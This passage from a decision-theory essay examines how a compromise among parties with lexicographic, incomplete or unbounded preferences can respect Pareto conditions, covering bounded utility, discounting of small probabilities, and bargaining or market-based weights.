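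No single number now gives Omar's weight relative to Hana's. The choice of row matters far more than the value of *c*, and strong Pareto doesn't determine which row to choose. Omar has good reason to refuse the second rule, because almost any act might slightly affect torture somewhere, so exact ties would be rare and he would hardly ever get any help. Hana could accept the first rule if *c* were low enough for her to expect less torture than without a compromise. But methods that equalize or multiply the parties' gains need each gain to be a single number.

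McCarthy and colleagues' rule also covers incomplete preferences. In their example, someone finds fame and love only roughly comparable, so she can't rank one unit of fame against one unit of love, but she prefers two units of either to one of the other. She values both infinitely more than money. A matrix can represent her utility, with one row for each way of weighing fame against love, and she prefers one option to another only if it is better in every row. Harsanyi's theorem is the special case in which every matrix has a single entry.

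An additional Pareto condition preserves such gaps in comparability. In its simple form, the condition is that if one party can't compare two options and everyone else is indifferent between them, the evaluator can't compare them either. This respects the party's uncertainty, but distant cooperators could follow the same rule and still have no guidance about which option to choose. Because the rule is linear, it is still additively separable, so each party can work out a local objective, although that objective is now a list or a matrix.

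### Limiting a party's influence

The compromise can limit Clara's influence by bounding her utility, say by counting no paintings beyond the first 1,000. Suppose she can have either 900 paintings for certain or a 1% chance of a million, and nobody else cares which. She prefers the gamble because its expected yield is 10,000 paintings. The evaluator scores it at 1% of 1,000, or 10, and chooses the 900. This violates ex ante Pareto as applied to Clara's actual preferences. She might still join, but only if she values the compromise's help in ordinary decisions more than the long shots she would have to give up.

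Bounding the total instead of each party's utility has the same drawback. Suppose the evaluator scores a total *T* at *T*/(1 + *T*), which is always less than 1. Mei has 10 units of well-being, and everyone else has 10 in total. Mei can take a gamble that gives her equal chances of gaining 11 and losing 10 and affects nobody else. She is risk-neutral, so she wants to take it, but it lowers the evaluator's expected score from 0.952 to 0.939.

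Kosonen proves that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable if the score is bounded both above and below. Suppose Mei likes an even chance of gaining or losing some fixed amount at least as much as no change. To agree with her no matter how well off everyone else was, the evaluator would have to value each further step of that size at least as much as the step before. The evaluator's score would then grow without limit. The problem doesn't arise for a fixed, finite number of parties with bounded utilities, because their weighted sum is also bounded.

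*Ignoring small probabilities* also violates independence. Suppose the evaluator ignores any chance below one in 1,000. She prefers a one-in-500 chance of 10,000 paintings to 10 paintings for certain. If we then add a three-in-four chance of nothing to both options, the chance of 10,000 paintings falls to one in 2,000, which she ignores, so she reverses her preference.

Ex ante Pareto can fail even if the parties, like the evaluator, ignore small probabilities. Suppose 2,000 people could each have a cake, but one of them, chosen at random, would die. Each person ignores the one-in-2,000 risk and wants the cake, while the evaluator sees that somebody is certain to die. If she treated each possible victim as a separate outcome, she would ignore all 2,000 possibilities even though one of them was certain to happen.

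A large universe makes this remedy even less attractive. If a billion correlated agents each take an independent one-in-a-million chance, about 1,000 will succeed, so an agent who ignores her own chance overlooks a benefit that is practically certain. Clara would also have to ignore the small chances that matter most to her, so she would join only if she gained enough elsewhere. Many theories that ignore small probabilities still face the conflict that Hong and Russell describe, because everyone's chance of a cake is the same in both games.

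A bounded or discounted evaluator may pass up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, and an unbounded one may give up something excellent for a tiny chance of something better. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call these attitudes *timid* and *reckless*, and show that every theory must permit timidity, require recklessness, or give up transitivity. But a compromise need not impose one attitude on everybody. It could limit Clara's influence according to her resources and let her be as reckless as she likes with her own share.

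The imaginary market from the cake problem would do this. Clara could offer Omar her ordinary projects in return for his long shot, and he would be free to refuse, so both would have reason to join. Even an infinite expectation would do little harm, because only Clara would have to compare her gambles. But we would lose Harsanyi's single ranking of all lotteries, with weights fixed in advance. The weights implied by the market would change with the parties' resources and opportunities, and distant parties would have to work out the same prices without trading.

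Choosing weights by the gains from trade has a similar drawback, and the result depends on how we measure gains. In the first version of the project example, the Nash solution selects the deal that gives Clara 1,000 paintings and Omar 0.9. If all of Clara's stakes were larger, her implied weight would be smaller. Equalizing gains in the original units would give each of them about 0.5 more than they get alone. Clara would then expect 10.5 paintings instead of 1,000, even though Omar would give up less than 0.1 for her to get the rest. Both would join under either rule, but neither rule works if Clara's expected utility is infinite both with and without the compromise, because her gain would then be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

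The simplest remedy is to exclude Clara, which violates strong Pareto but not ex ante Pareto. She would then have no reason to take part, so Omar would lose her ten projects and get 0.5 instead of 0.9. The same policy would exclude total utilitarians who see no limit to the value of additional happy lives, even though their concern for distant places makes them well suited to this kind of cooperation.
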